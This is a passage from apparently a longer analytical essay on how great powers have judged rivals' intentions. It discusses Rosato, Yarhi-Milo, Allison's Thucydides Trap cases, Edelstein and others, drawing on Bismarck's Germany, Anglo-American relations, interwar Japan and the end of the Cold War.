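Rosato rejects the claim that either side came to trust the other. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he disputes several supposed cases of mutual trust, including this one. His chapter *The End of the Cold War* covers the arms treaties and the Soviet withdrawals, and he argues that Washington and Moscow remained acutely uncertain of each other's intentions until the end. In his view, the United States kept competing because it was unsure, and the Soviet Union stopped because it could not afford to continue. Rosato therefore needs an argument like Brooks and Wohlforth's, since his theory would otherwise predict that an uncertain Soviet Union would have kept competing too.

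The evidence supports Rosato's argument for Bush, Scowcroft and Gates in 1989, but Reagan and Shultz are harder for him to explain. They came to view Soviet intentions more favourably in the spring of 1988, when the American defence establishment believed that Soviet military power was still growing and that the Warsaw Pact, Moscow's alliance, had a strong advantage over NATO in almost every category of forces. American perceptions of the balance did not change until late 1989, after the Soviet cuts had begun. Reagan and Shultz therefore changed their minds more than a year before they could have thought the Soviet Union too weak to be dangerous.

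However, Reagan did not have to risk much on his new opinion. The INF Treaty favoured the United States and came with inspections, and he kept his missile defence programme. Gorbachev had hoped to sign a treaty in 1988 that would halve long-range nuclear weapons, but the US Navy objected to limits on its cruise missiles, some of Reagan's advisers wanted to go slowly, and Bush did not want an arms deal during his election campaign. To count this delay as evidence, Rosato would have to show that uncertainty about Soviet aims caused it. Naval interests and election tactics explain much of it, and both could have delayed a treaty even with a country the president trusted.

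For Bush, trust is much harder to separate from Soviet weakness. In July 1989, before the Berlin Wall opened, he decided to seek a summit, but by the time he met Gorbachev the Soviet Union had lost most of its position in Eastern Europe. Major American concessions came later still. Bush signed the treaty cutting conventional forces in Europe in November 1990, after Gorbachev had accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991. The Soviet Union could still have destroyed the United States on any of these dates, but it had lost the ability to overrun Western Europe.

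In September 1991, a month after the failed coup, Bush ordered home nearly all American short-range nuclear weapons based abroad. Gorbachev matched him within days. The order was Bush's boldest unilateral step, but it is poor evidence that he had come to trust Moscow. By then one of his main worries was that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads, and he hoped Moscow would pull them back too.

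## Rising powers whose aims changed as they grew

Robert Gates's worry about who might replace Gorbachev applies to any judgement of a rival, because a judgement that is accurate today may be wrong in twenty years. The danger is greatest with a rising power, a state whose wealth and military strength are growing faster than its rivals', since it may be too strong to stop by the time its aims have changed.

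When a friendly state turns hostile, it may have been hostile all along, as people tend to conclude, or its leaders may have meant what they said and their successors wanted more. In the second case, the early observers made no mistake. Often the leaders would have liked more but thought it too risky or too expensive. An observer who simply calls such a state peaceful misses that its restraint could end if the risk or expense fell.

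### Germany after 1871

Between 1864 and 1871 Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France in turn and united Germany under its king. Disraeli, then Britain's opposition leader, said that the war with France had destroyed the balance of power. Germany did not fight another great power until 1914, although anyone who judged it by those seven years would have expected another war soon.

Chancellor Bismarck said that Germany was satisfied with what it had, and his private papers support this. In an 1877 note, he said he did not want more territory. He wanted every power except France to need Germany, and he wanted the powers' relations with each other to keep them from combining against it. In 1887 he signed a secret treaty with Russia, and when senior officers pressed for a preventive war against the Russians that winter, he refused. Observers in the 1880s who thought Germany had limited aims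 in Europe were right.

They had some reason for doubt. In 1875 a Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight, and German officials hinted at a preventive attack on France until Britain and Russia warned them off. Bismarck's restraint owed a lot to his fear of a hostile coalition, so it depended on the chancellor taking that danger seriously and on Germany being too weak to ignore it.

Germany soon had more power and less cautious leaders. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), a Harvard collection of contests between rising and established powers, reports that Germany's share of world manufacturing grew from 4.8% in 1860 to 14.8% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890. The new government let the Russian treaty lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. In 1897 Wilhelm put Bülow in charge of foreign policy and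 Tirpitz in charge of the navy office, and in December Bülow told the Reichstag that Germany wanted its own place in the sun. The new course, which Germans called world policy, meant seeking colonies and influence overseas and building the fleet that set off the naval race with Britain.

An observer in 1880 could have predicted Germany's growth, but could hardly have predicted that Wilhelm II would be Kaiser by the end of 1888. His father, Frederick III, was more liberal and friendlier to Britain, but died of throat cancer that year after 99 days on the throne. If Frederick had been healthy, he might have reigned into the twentieth century. He would still have faced the same industrialists and nationalist leagues, so it is hard to say how different his policy would have been.

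### Britain and the rising United States

In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration of the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, declared that his country was practically sovereign on the American continent. In January 1896 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, told his finance minister that war with the United States in the fairly near future had become "something more than a possibility".

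Britain agreed to arbitration, and in 1899 the tribunal awarded it most of the disputed land. Its larger concession was to accept that Washington could interfere in such a dispute at all. By then the United States had taken Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain and annexed Hawaii. It also wanted a canal across Central America, but an 1850 treaty with Britain barred either country from controlling one alone. A first agreement to change this in 1900 still banned fortifications, and the US Senate insisted on amendments that Britain rejected. The Hay-Pauncefote Treaty of November 1901 let the United States build and run the canal alone and omitted the ban. The Belfer Center quotes the historian Anne Orde's summary that by the end of 1903 Britain had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska and received nothing in return.

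Some British leaders did trust the Americans. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, said in 1896 that a war between the two countries would be an absurdity as well as a crime. But other officials were thinking mainly of American strength. Lord Selborne, who headed the Admiralty, wrote in 1901 that he would never quarrel with the United States if he could avoid it, because the Americans could easily afford a navy larger than Britain's. The Admiralty quietly left the American navy out of its rule that the British fleet should match the next two largest combined. In 1904 the navy's professional head thought that planning for a war with the United States was a waste of time, because Britain was bound to lose. Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have cut the United States down to "manageable proportions".

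Britain's accommodation of the United States is therefore weak evidence that Britain judged American intentions correctly. A British government that expected American hostility might also have given way to a country it could not beat, particularly while Germany was building a fleet much closer to Britain.

The reassuring judgement was still largely correct for Britain. The United States wanted to dominate its own region and to trade in Asia, and Britain could accept both without losing its security. Spain would have judged differently, and so would the Filipinos, who declared independence in 1898 and then had to fight an American army. A state can have limited aims towards one country and expansionist aims towards another, so a rival's behaviour towards weaker neighbours is an uncertain guide to its plans for its equals.

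American aims did grow. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States won naval parity with Britain and got Britain to end its alliance with Japan. In 1956 it used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw from the Suez Canal. Salisbury would have hated these outcomes, but none of them threatened Britain's independence.

In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong et al., 2020), Jack Levy finds it plausible that the Americans were content with the international order and only wanted a larger share of its benefits. He also quotes other scholars' explanations for the peace between Britain and the United States, including similar institutions, American distance from European quarrels and British investors' profits in America. These conditions gave both governments reasons to avoid war even when they distrusted each other.

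### Japan between Washington and Manchuria

In 1915 Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan wide economic and territorial privileges. In 1922 Japan signed the Washington treaties. It accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, promised to respect China's independence, and joined a four-power agreement that replaced its alliance with Britain. The Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Japan also returned the former German holdings in Shandong to China, and in October it withdrew its last troops from mainland Siberia.

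In 1923 Franklin Roosevelt, then out of office, published an article called "Shall We Trust Japan?" and answered that Americans should. Eighteen years later, as president, he froze Japan's assets. In December 1924 Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, wrote to the prime minister that he did not believe there was the slightest chance of a war with Japan in their lifetime, but war began seventeen years later. Churchill was trying to hold down naval spending, so he had an obvious interest in believing war was unlikely, just as admirals who wanted more ships had an interest in believing the opposite.

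Roosevelt and Churchill were right about the Japanese government of the time. The naval treaty is weak evidence of this, because a Japan that planned to expand would also have wanted to stop the Americans from outbuilding it. Japan's withdrawal from Shandong and Siberia is better evidence. So is what Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister and Japan's chief delegate, told his ministry from Washington. He argued that a modern war needed money as well as weapons, that only the United States could lend Japan enough, and that Japan therefore could not fight the United States. In 1925 the army disbanded four of its 21 divisions. Shidehara, foreign minister for most of the period from 1924 to 1931, tried to protect Japan's position in China through trade and negotiation.

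Kato's reasoning was sincere, but it depended on foreign trade and loans continuing to offer Japan more than conquest could. By 1931 it was much harder to believe they would. Chinese Nationalists had brought most of China under one government and wanted to take back the privileges foreigners held there, including Japan's in Manchuria. The American immigration law of 1924 had barred Japanese immigrants, insulting moderates in Japan who had argued for cooperation. After 1929 the price of raw silk, Japan's main export to the United States, roughly halved.

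Many Japanese officers had never shared Kato's view. Kanji Kato, his naval adviser at Washington and no relation, considered the ratio a humiliation. In 1928 officers in Manchuria murdered the local Chinese ruler and escaped serious punishment. After Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted a further naval treaty in 1930 against the naval staff's advice, a nationalist shot him. Most of the officers who seized Manchuria in September 1931 had wanted to expand for years, but civilians had since lost the power to stop them.

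The Belfer Center's summary of Japan's rise skips from the demands of 1915 to the invasion of 1931, so Japan appears to have pursued a single expansionist course. A British or American official who had believed that in 1925 would have been right about Japan's aims in 1941 but would have misjudged the government then in power.

### Whether power creates ambition

Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998) argues that states want more abroad as their governments become able to draw on more of the nation's wealth. The United States was already rich in the 1870s, but it had a weak central government and a small navy, and it passed up most of its chances to expand. After about 1889, when the presidency and the navy were stronger, it took most of the chances that arose. Mearsheimer goes further than Zakaria. He thinks any great power will try to dominate its region once it can, so its aims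 stay modest only while it is weak.

The idea that growing power produces ambition explains the United States better than Germany, which already had the best army in Europe in 1871 but did not use it to take more land under Bismarck. Japan is the hardest case, because it turned to conquest in 1931, in the middle of an economic slump. If power alone produced ambition, the slump should have made Japan more cautious than it was in 1922.

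In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that great wars usually start when a militarily strong state expects to decline. Germany before 1914 is his best case. By the Belfer Center's figures, Germans expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one by 1917, and French-financed railways were cutting Russia's mobilisation time to two weeks, when the German war plan assumed six. Moltke therefore had good reason to want war sooner. But German leaders were optimistic in 1897, so fear of decline cannot explain why they adopted world policy then. Copeland's argument fits Japan in 1931 better, since its officers feared losing Manchuria to a reviving China.

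If growing power creates ambition, a rival becomes more dangerous as its economy grows. But if decline creates ambition, the most dangerous moment may come when growth stops, and trying to slow the rival down could bring that moment forward.

### Putting off the problem

Established powers often help rising states grow, which seems odd if states often change their aims as they grow. Edelstein (2017), in *Over the Horizon*, attributes this to how much weight leaders give the future. An established power can spend resources now to hold back a rising one, or it can cooperate, profit from it, and deal with any threat later.

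Suppose, with invented figures, that containing a rival today would cost 10. There is a 40% chance that the rival will turn hostile in twenty years, and dealing with it then would cost 50, so the expected cost of waiting is 20. Leaders who discount future costs at 5% a year value that at only 7.5 today, so they will wait. Leaders who discount at 2% value it at 13.5, so they should act now, even though they have the same opinion of the rival's intentions. Waiting may also let the government learn more about the rival before it has to decide, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

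Mearsheimer and Rosato treat uncertainty about a rival's future intentions as a reason to compete, whereas Edelstein argues that it is often a reason to delay competing, because doing so avoids a certain burden now when the threat is uncertain. Edelstein's account fits Britain's treatment of the United States, although by 1901 Britain could hardly have contained the Americans even if it had wanted to.

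Edelstein also applies his argument to the 1920s, when he says Britain was too absorbed in short-term economic problems to deal with the long-term danger from Germany. The German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, signed the Locarno treaties in 1925 and accepted Germany's western border. Weeks earlier, he had written privately to the former crown prince that he wanted to recover Danzig and the Polish Corridor. Germany wanted Polish territory before Hitler took power, though Stresemann was willing to wait for it. Hitler's plans for a racial empire in the east went far beyond Stresemann's aims.

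An article in War on the Rocks uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States and China cooperated for decades. Washington was busy with more immediate threats, while Beijing was content to bide its time. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* contrasts this with Mearsheimer's view that American trade with China rested on naive hopes of changing the country.

Leaders who trade with a rising power have therefore not necessarily misread it, since they may have seen the risk and accepted it. The Modern War Institute's review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, objects that Edelstein gives no way to measure leaders' time horizons. Without one, a historian could conclude that any government that cooperated was short-sighted. Private documents can help show whether leaders misread a risk or accepted it. Selborne's letter of 1901 shows that the minister saw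 what the Americans might become and decided to live with it, whereas Churchill, in his letter about Japan, dismissed the danger altogether.

### Justifying the claim

Leaders of established powers also judge a rising state by how it justifies its demands. Goddard (2018) argues in *When Right Makes Might* that these justifications matter more than the state's weapons or behaviour, because the same conquest can have offensive or defensive motives. Other powers tend to think a rising state's aims are limited, and to accommodate it, if it can present its demands as consistent with accepted rules. They tend to resist a state that attacks those rules, even if that state is weak.

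Goddard's two conditions are that the rising state can address several audiences at once and that the established power fears the rules it cares about are already weakening. Bismarck met the first in 1863–64, when he appealed to both German nationalists and conservative monarchs over the same dispute with Denmark. In Goddard's account, Britain, Austria and Russia decided that Prussia's aims were benign. Austria fought beside Prussia against Denmark, and two years later Prussia attacked Austria.

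The Austrian example suggests that Goddard explains what observers believed better than she explains whether they were right. An expansionist state can offer a respectable argument as easily as a friendly speech. In *Roundtable XI-14* (Krebs, Edelstein and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Goddard's book, Carla Norrlof argues that threats to the established order are often obvious and that great powers respond to them whatever the rhetoric. Edelstein suggests that leaders who want to avoid a confrontation can usually find something reassuring in what a rival has said. If so, they would cite the rival's justifications to support a policy they had chosen for other reasons.

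Goddard's American case covers 1817–23, long before the Venezuela crisis. Ali Wyne, another of the reviewers, thinks a study of the end of the nineteenth century would have given less credit to American rhetoric, which was often not reassuring by then, and more to Britain's troubles elsewhere. The Venezuela crisis supports Wyne, because Britain gave way even though Olney had claimed that the United States was practically sovereign on the American continent.

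A state's rhetoric can also change the state itself. Michelle Murray takes from Goddard's book the idea that Bismarck's appeals to nationalism helped establish a militaristic nationalism, which later contributed to Germany's world policy. Murray objects that the book does not specify how this happens. But a leader who uses nationalism for limited purposes could plausibly leave his successors with a public that expects more.

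### Allison's twelve wars in sixteen cases

*Destined for War* (2017), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known attempt to draw a general lesson from rising powers. It uses the Belfer Center's collection of sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of the cases ended in war. Allison calls the danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta made war inevitable. He does not think war between the United States and China is inevitable, but he thinks the record should worry people.

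According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the project's researchers took the rivalries that standard histories describe as between a rising and a ruling power, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They tried to include every case rather than a sample, which would avoid selection bias, but they admit that there is no agreed measure of national power. The project also never formally defines "rising" or "ruling", as a replication study at New York University points out, so nobody can check whether the list is complete.

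Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, argues that it is not. Japan's economy overtook those of Britain, France and Germany without a war, Germany's overtook Russia's, and China's has since overtaken all five. In an earlier commentary, RSIS's *Thucydides’ Trap* (2019), Chan listed missing wars as well, including Prussia's with Austria in 1866 and America's with Spain in 1898. (The commentary also lists the Crimean War as missing, but the case file includes it.) Another analysis, *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap*, sorts the original sixteen cases by whether alliances were involved. The results depend heavily on what one counts:

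| Cases counted | Wars | Cases | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Rivalries that began before 1945 | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| Rivalries that began later | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Rivalries with alliances | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Rivalries without alliances | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| The original list plus Chan's nine economic overtakings | 12 | 25 | 48% |
| The same, plus the wars of 1866 and 1898 | 14 | 27 | 52% |

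At least one of Chan's additions, Japan overtaking Britain, does not belong, because Japan was an American ally at the time and did not threaten to displace the British from anything. One of Allison's peaceful cases, reunified Germany against Britain and France since the 1990s, is doubtful for the same reasons. Excluding it raises the share of his cases that ended in war to 80%. The gap between rivalries with and without alliances is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with so few cases, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

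The sixteen cases are not independent either. The Second World War counts twice, once for Germany and once for Japan, while Japan's separate wars with China and Russia count as a single case. Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that an appendix to Allison's book discusses the objection that the data set is too small. Even sixteen independent cases would be compatible with an underlying rate of war between about 50% and 90%.

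Allison's labels can hide who was afraid of whom and lead readers to focus on the wrong pair of countries. He treats the First World War mainly as a contest between Britain and Germany, but Levy answers that their naval race was basically over by 1911–12 and that Germany mainly feared Russia. Germany, the stronger state, attacked before a rising Russia could catch up, and the war began over a conflict between Austria and Serbia.

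Allison's count also doesn't measure whether the governments understood each other. He counts the British-American case among his four successes, although Salisbury had wrongly expected a war. British ministers had finally judged Hitler's aims correctly by the summer of 1939, yet Britain's war with Germany that year is one of the twelve failures.

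## How often great powers were right: the scholars' counts

Allison counted wars, which reveal little about what governments believed. Two other political scientists, Sebastian Rosato and Keren Yarhi-Milo, used archives to study those beliefs. Rosato asked whether great powers ever became confident that a rival was peaceful, and Yarhi-Milo asked what kind of evidence changed officials' minds. Neither counted how often governments judged rivals correctly, but their work helps explain why that rate is so hard to calculate.

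### Rosato's five pairs

In "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (2014/15), Rosato went through the kinds of evidence a government might use to judge a rival's intentions, from its political system to its choice of weapons, and argued that none was reliable. His argument about institutions is among the weaker ones. In his summary for International Security, he said that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties for breaking the rules. But the UN Charter commits members to refrain from using force against one another's territory, and League members imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia. Even so, membership is weak evidence that a great power is peaceful, because the sanctions did not stop Italy and five great powers can veto any UN penalty against themselves.

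Rosato extended the argument in his 2021 book. Its chapter *Against Optimism* rejects six claims about how a government could learn a rival's intentions. The first is that a government can sometimes get direct access to those intentions. Three more are that it can infer them from the rival's declarations, interests or actions. The last two are that many weak clues can add up to a strong one, and that a rival's current intentions are a guide to its later ones.

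The claim about weak clues is the biggest threat to his case. Suppose a rival does four unrelated things, each twice as likely from a state with limited aims as from an expansionist one. An observer who was 50% confident that the rival's aims were limited should now be 94% confident. But if one expansionist state in five is patient enough to do all four as a disguise, the four clues together favour limited aims by at most five to one. The observer's confidence then cannot rise above 83%, even with more clues of the same kind. Only an action that even a patient deceiver would refuse to take could raise it further. Gorbachev's acceptance of the loss of Eastern Europe comes close to being such an action.

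Rosato then tested his theory on five pairs of states. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, explains that he chose the cases in which his opponents were most confident that great powers had trusted each other. This is a sensible design, because if trust was missing even there, it was probably missing elsewhere too. Each pair offers some evidence of trust and some of doubt:

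| Pair and period | A sign of trust | A sign of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1871–90 | The secret treaty of 1887 | German officers pressed for a preventive war that winter. |
| Britain and the United States, 1895–1906 | Britain let the Americans control and fortify a canal. | Selborne noted that the Americans could afford a larger navy than Britain's. |
| France and Germany, 1919–30 | The Locarno treaties of 1925 | France decided to build the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts. |
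| Japan and the United States, 1919–30 | The naval limits of 1922 | Each navy planned for a war against the other. |
| The Soviet Union and the United States, 1985–90 | The INF Treaty | Bush paused to review Soviet aims. |

Rosato argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* that the governments in all five pairs were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and therefore competed for security. It is plausible that they were uncertain, but two historians could reasonably disagree about whether the uncertainty was acute, and an archive as large as a foreign ministry's will nearly always contain evidence that some official was worried.

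The claim that uncertainty made them compete is less secure. Irfan reports Rosato's view that Britain stopped competing with the United States, and the Soviet Union later did the same, because they lacked the resources to continue. If a state that competes is acting on uncertainty and a state that stops has run out of money, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the theory. The best test would be a state that could afford to compete but did not. The United States in the 1920s is a possible example, because Congress let the navy fall below the strength that the Washington treaty allowed. (Thrift and a wish to stay out of foreign quarrels may explain this as well as trust in Japan does.)

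Irfan also asks whether a state that can no longer afford to compete is still a great power. This is a fair question about the Soviet Union in 1990, but less so about Britain in 1901, which was still competing hard with other rivals closer to home.

Five pairs is also a small sample. Even if only 55% of such pairs were acutely uncertain, a random sample of five would consist entirely of acutely uncertain pairs about 5% of the time. Rosato's evidence is stronger than that figure implies because he chose cases where trust was most likely, but "rarely if ever" is still a strong conclusion to draw from five pairs.

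### Certainty and enough confidence to act

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen answered Rosato's article in *International Security* in the winter of 2015/16. Each had already published a theory of how states judge one another that would be wrong if Rosato was right.

In both Glaser's and Kydd's theories, a government needs only enough confidence about another's intentions to make cooperation worth the risk, not certainty.

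Suppose that arming would cost a government 20 and would prevent a loss of 100 if its rival turned out to be expansionist. The government should arm if it puts the chance of this at 50%, since its expected loss without arming is 50, but not if it puts the chance at 10%, since its expected loss is then 10. Rosato could correctly say that it might be wrong in either case, but evidence that moved its estimate from 50% to 10% would still be very valuable because it would change what the government should do.

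Rosato's best reply is that great powers stand to lose far more than 100. If the loss were 1,000, the government should arm unless it thought the chance that its rival was expansionist was below 2%, and the evidence will hardly ever justify that much confidence. His pessimism therefore depends on how much a state would lose by trusting wrongly, as well as on how little it can know. A state behind an ocean, or with nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, would lose less than one with an open land frontier. It can also take small steps first, as Reagan did when he signed a missile treaty with inspections, which did not require him to be sure of Gorbachev.

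The example leaves out the possibility that arming makes the rival more dangerous, an omission that favours Rosato. A government that accounts for this risk should demand somewhat stronger evidence of hostility before it arms.

Rosato's other reply is that a rival's intentions can change. This is his strongest argument, and Germany after Bismarck and Japan after 1931 support it. But it is an argument for keeping some insurance, and how much a state needs depends on how quickly it could rearm if its rival's intentions changed.

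Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that, for three reasons, a state will usually find it harder to convince a rival that it is friendly than that it is willing to fight.

A leader who publicly threatens war and means it faces no penalty for the threat, because the public punishes only leaders who back down. Friendly promises rarely work this way, because the public is often hawkish and will not punish a leader for breaking one. Experiments have found that the penalty for a broken assurance is weaker than for a broken threat, or absent. The remaining ways to reassure a rival, such as cutting forces, require sacrifices even from an honest state. Honest states are therefore reluctant to use them, which makes it easier for dishonest states to imitate the little that honest states do.

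Shifts in power make this worse. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its aims, because a stronger rival could still hold it back. Threats do not have this problem, since a state willing to fight now will be even more willing once it is stronger.

Observers also cannot always tell which issue an action is about. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept high tariffs while Britain kept its market open. British observers could not easily tell whether the Americans disliked an open trading system or liked it and were happy to let Britain bear the burden of supporting it.

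Yoder presents these as obstacles and does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. He also notes a somewhat comforting result from formal models, in which the greediest states often do not bother to reassure anyone because what they want is valuable enough to pursue at once. Hitler fits this poorly, since he gave peaceful speeches while Germany was weak.

### Ideology and regime type

Haas and Owen disagree with Rosato about another kind of evidence, a rival's political beliefs and institutions. Haas argued in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) that leaders feel most threatened by states whose ideology is furthest from their own, partly because they fear those states' ideas will spread at home. Owen argued in *Liberal Peace, Liberal War* (1997) that liberals trust the states they regard as liberal. In his account, Americans were more willing to settle the Venezuela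 dispute peacefully because many had come to see Britain as a democracy.

Rosato answers that nationalism is stronger than any ideology two states share. His main counterexample, Germany's war against other liberal powers from 1914, is weak evidence against Owen's theory. That theory is about how people see a rival, and hardly anyone in Britain or the United States saw wartime Germany as liberal. A few counterexamples also cannot refute a claim about what usually happens. For that, Rosato would need to show that liberal states are as suspicious of each other as they are of everyone else.

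A theory of which states governments trust does not show that their trust is well placed. Weinberger judged Gorbachev by his communism and was wrong, as was Stalin when his beliefs about capitalism led him to expect Britain and America to fall out. Rumbold, however, learned a great deal from Hitler's ideology, because he studied Hitler's own stated programme and then looked for signs that he was carrying it out. The label "communist" or "capitalist" covered too many possible foreign policies to be nearly as useful. A change in a rival's institutions, such as Gorbachev's contested elections, is better evidence than its label.

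### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how officials judge a rival's intentions. The behaviour thesis is that they watch for actions that demand sacrifice or commitment from the rival, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing an arms treaty. The capabilities thesis is that they watch the rival's military forces. Yarhi-Milo's own selective attention thesis is that leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal experience, especially meetings, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually counting weapons.

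Her cases were the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, the Reagan administration's view from 1985 to 1988, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939. She reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials. She sorted officials' judgements of the other state into three categories: expansionist (is determined to extend its power), opportunistic (would like more power but won't pursue it if the likely losses look high), and status quo (wants only to keep its position). She then checked whether officials changed their minds when each thesis predicted they would, and whether they gave the reasons it predicted.

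| Thesis | Support among leaders | Support among intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Moderate | Weak |
| Capabilities | Weak | Strong |
| Selective attention | Strong | Strong |

In the Carter case, three men read the same events differently. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, distrusted Moscow from the start. In February 1978, as Soviet and Cuban forces supported Ethiopia in its war with Somalia, he gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet weapons. By early 1979 he was convinced that the Soviet Union had a grand design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was only exploiting opportunities in Africa, and Carter wavered between the two views. In 1979 reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused a panic in Washington, until officials realised that the brigade had been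 there since 1962.

Carter made up his mind in December 1979, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. He said it had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his presidency. Yarhi-Milo thinks Carter's reaction was partly personal. Carter had met Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna that June and believed they understood each other, and he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance saw the invasion as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and still thought so long afterwards.

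Soviet records released since the 1990s mostly support Vance's view of the Soviet motive. The Politburo feared that the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, would turn to the United States, and historians have not found a plan to push on to the Persian Gulf. But Vance deserves only limited credit, because he had said much the same about Ethiopia and would probably have said it about Afghanistan whatever the records later showed.

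American intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet aims in these years, but they argued almost entirely from Soviet military strength. The military agencies thought the Soviet Union was expansionist, while the CIA and the State Department's analysts thought it was opportunistic. Agencies that gave lower estimates of Soviet forces generally also thought Soviet aims were more moderate. The analysts did not always notice that their reasoning was circular. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces, then inferred intentions from those estimates.

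British service chiefs reasoned similarly about Germany, estimating in April 1938 that its army would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the military attaché in Berlin correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939, when he expected German forces to be at peak efficiency. He also started from German readiness, so his success does not show that counting weapons was a mistake. The chiefs may have been counting the wrong thing, since Hitler cared more about his lead over his enemies than about being fully prepared.

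Leaders paid little attention to the intelligence estimates in either of the Cold War cases. If Carter disagreed with the CIA about what Brezhnev would do next, Stansfield Turner, the agency's director, felt he had to allow for Carter having met Brezhnev. Such deference could be risky, since Chamberlain had met Hitler and still misjudged him.

The study covers only officials of Western democracies, because other governments have not released enough records. The British chiefs were not responsible for political intelligence, so their habit of counting may reflect the job they were given. The selective attention thesis is rather hard to refute, because nearly any disagreement between two leaders fits the idea that they found different things credible. Yarhi-Milo admits that the thesis cannot predict when a person will change their mind, only who is likely to do so sooner.

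Lord Halifax does not fit even that prediction well. In March 1938, he and Chamberlain both thought Hitler's aims were limited. Both had met Hitler by late September, but by then only Halifax had become suspicious.

Yarhi-Milo chose not to judge whether any of these officials were right, because she would have had to establish what German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were.

### Rational but mistaken

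A government can reason well and still be wrong. In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) call a decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from real deliberation. By this standard, they find most states are rational most of the time, even when they fail. They count Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor as rational. Their exceptions include Tirpitz's risk theory and Britain's refusal, until early 1939, to prepare an army to fight on the continent.

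This usefully corrects the habit of calling every lost war a blunder, but it shifts the disagreement to which theories are credible. Japan's leaders did deliberate, and their fear of running out of oil was well founded. Their hope that Americans would lose heart was much less credible, because the Japanese army had never properly studied the United States as an enemy. If the plan depended on that hope, Mearsheimer and Rosato judged it generously.

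Yarhi-Milo criticised the book in *Foreign Affairs*. Mearsheimer and Rosato complained in the exchange that followed, *Thinking Like a State* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo 2024), that she had never defined rationality herself. Her 2013 study had described relying on personal impressions as in some sense rational, though likely to lead leaders into decisions that do not serve them well. By that description, Chamberlain made an understandable use of weak evidence at Munich. He was still wrong, and whether to call his error irrational matters little for the historical count.

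### Why studying wars misleads

Much of the evidence that governments misread each other comes from studies of how wars began. In *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), Jack Levy argued that the mistakes most likely to contribute to war are misjudgments of the capabilities and intentions of enemies and third states. Hitler made such a mistake about a third state, Britain, in 1939. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis found that both overestimating and underestimating a rival's hostility have led to war.

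Neither finding shows how often governments are wrong. Suppose governments make 1,000 judgements of their rivals and 70% are right. If war follows 5% of the right judgements and 30% of the wrong ones, there would be 35 wars after right judgements and 90 after wrong ones. Then 72% of the wars would follow a misreading, even though most judgements were right.

Exactly the same wars would also result if only 28% of judgements were right and the chance of war were always 12.5%, whether or not a state misread its rival.

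| | Governments usually right, misreading dangerous | Governments usually wrong, misreading harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 700 | 280 |
| Wars that follow them | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong judgements | 300 | 720 |
| Wars that follow them | 90 | 90 |
| Share of wars that follow a misreading | 72% | 72% |

These worlds differ in the 875 judgements that were not followed by war. Few people write books about those judgements, and a historian who studied only the 125 wars could not tell the worlds apart.

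Misplaced trust is also easier to detect than misplaced suspicion. A government that trusts an aggressor discovers its mistake when the attack comes, but one that arms against a harmless rival may never discover its mistake, because it can conclude that its weapons prevented an attack. Histories of war therefore probably include too many leaders who, like Chamberlain, trusted an aggressor, and too few officials who were needlessly afraid. A suspicious government can also make a rival hostile by acting on its fears, as when the American advance in Korea gave China a reason to fight.

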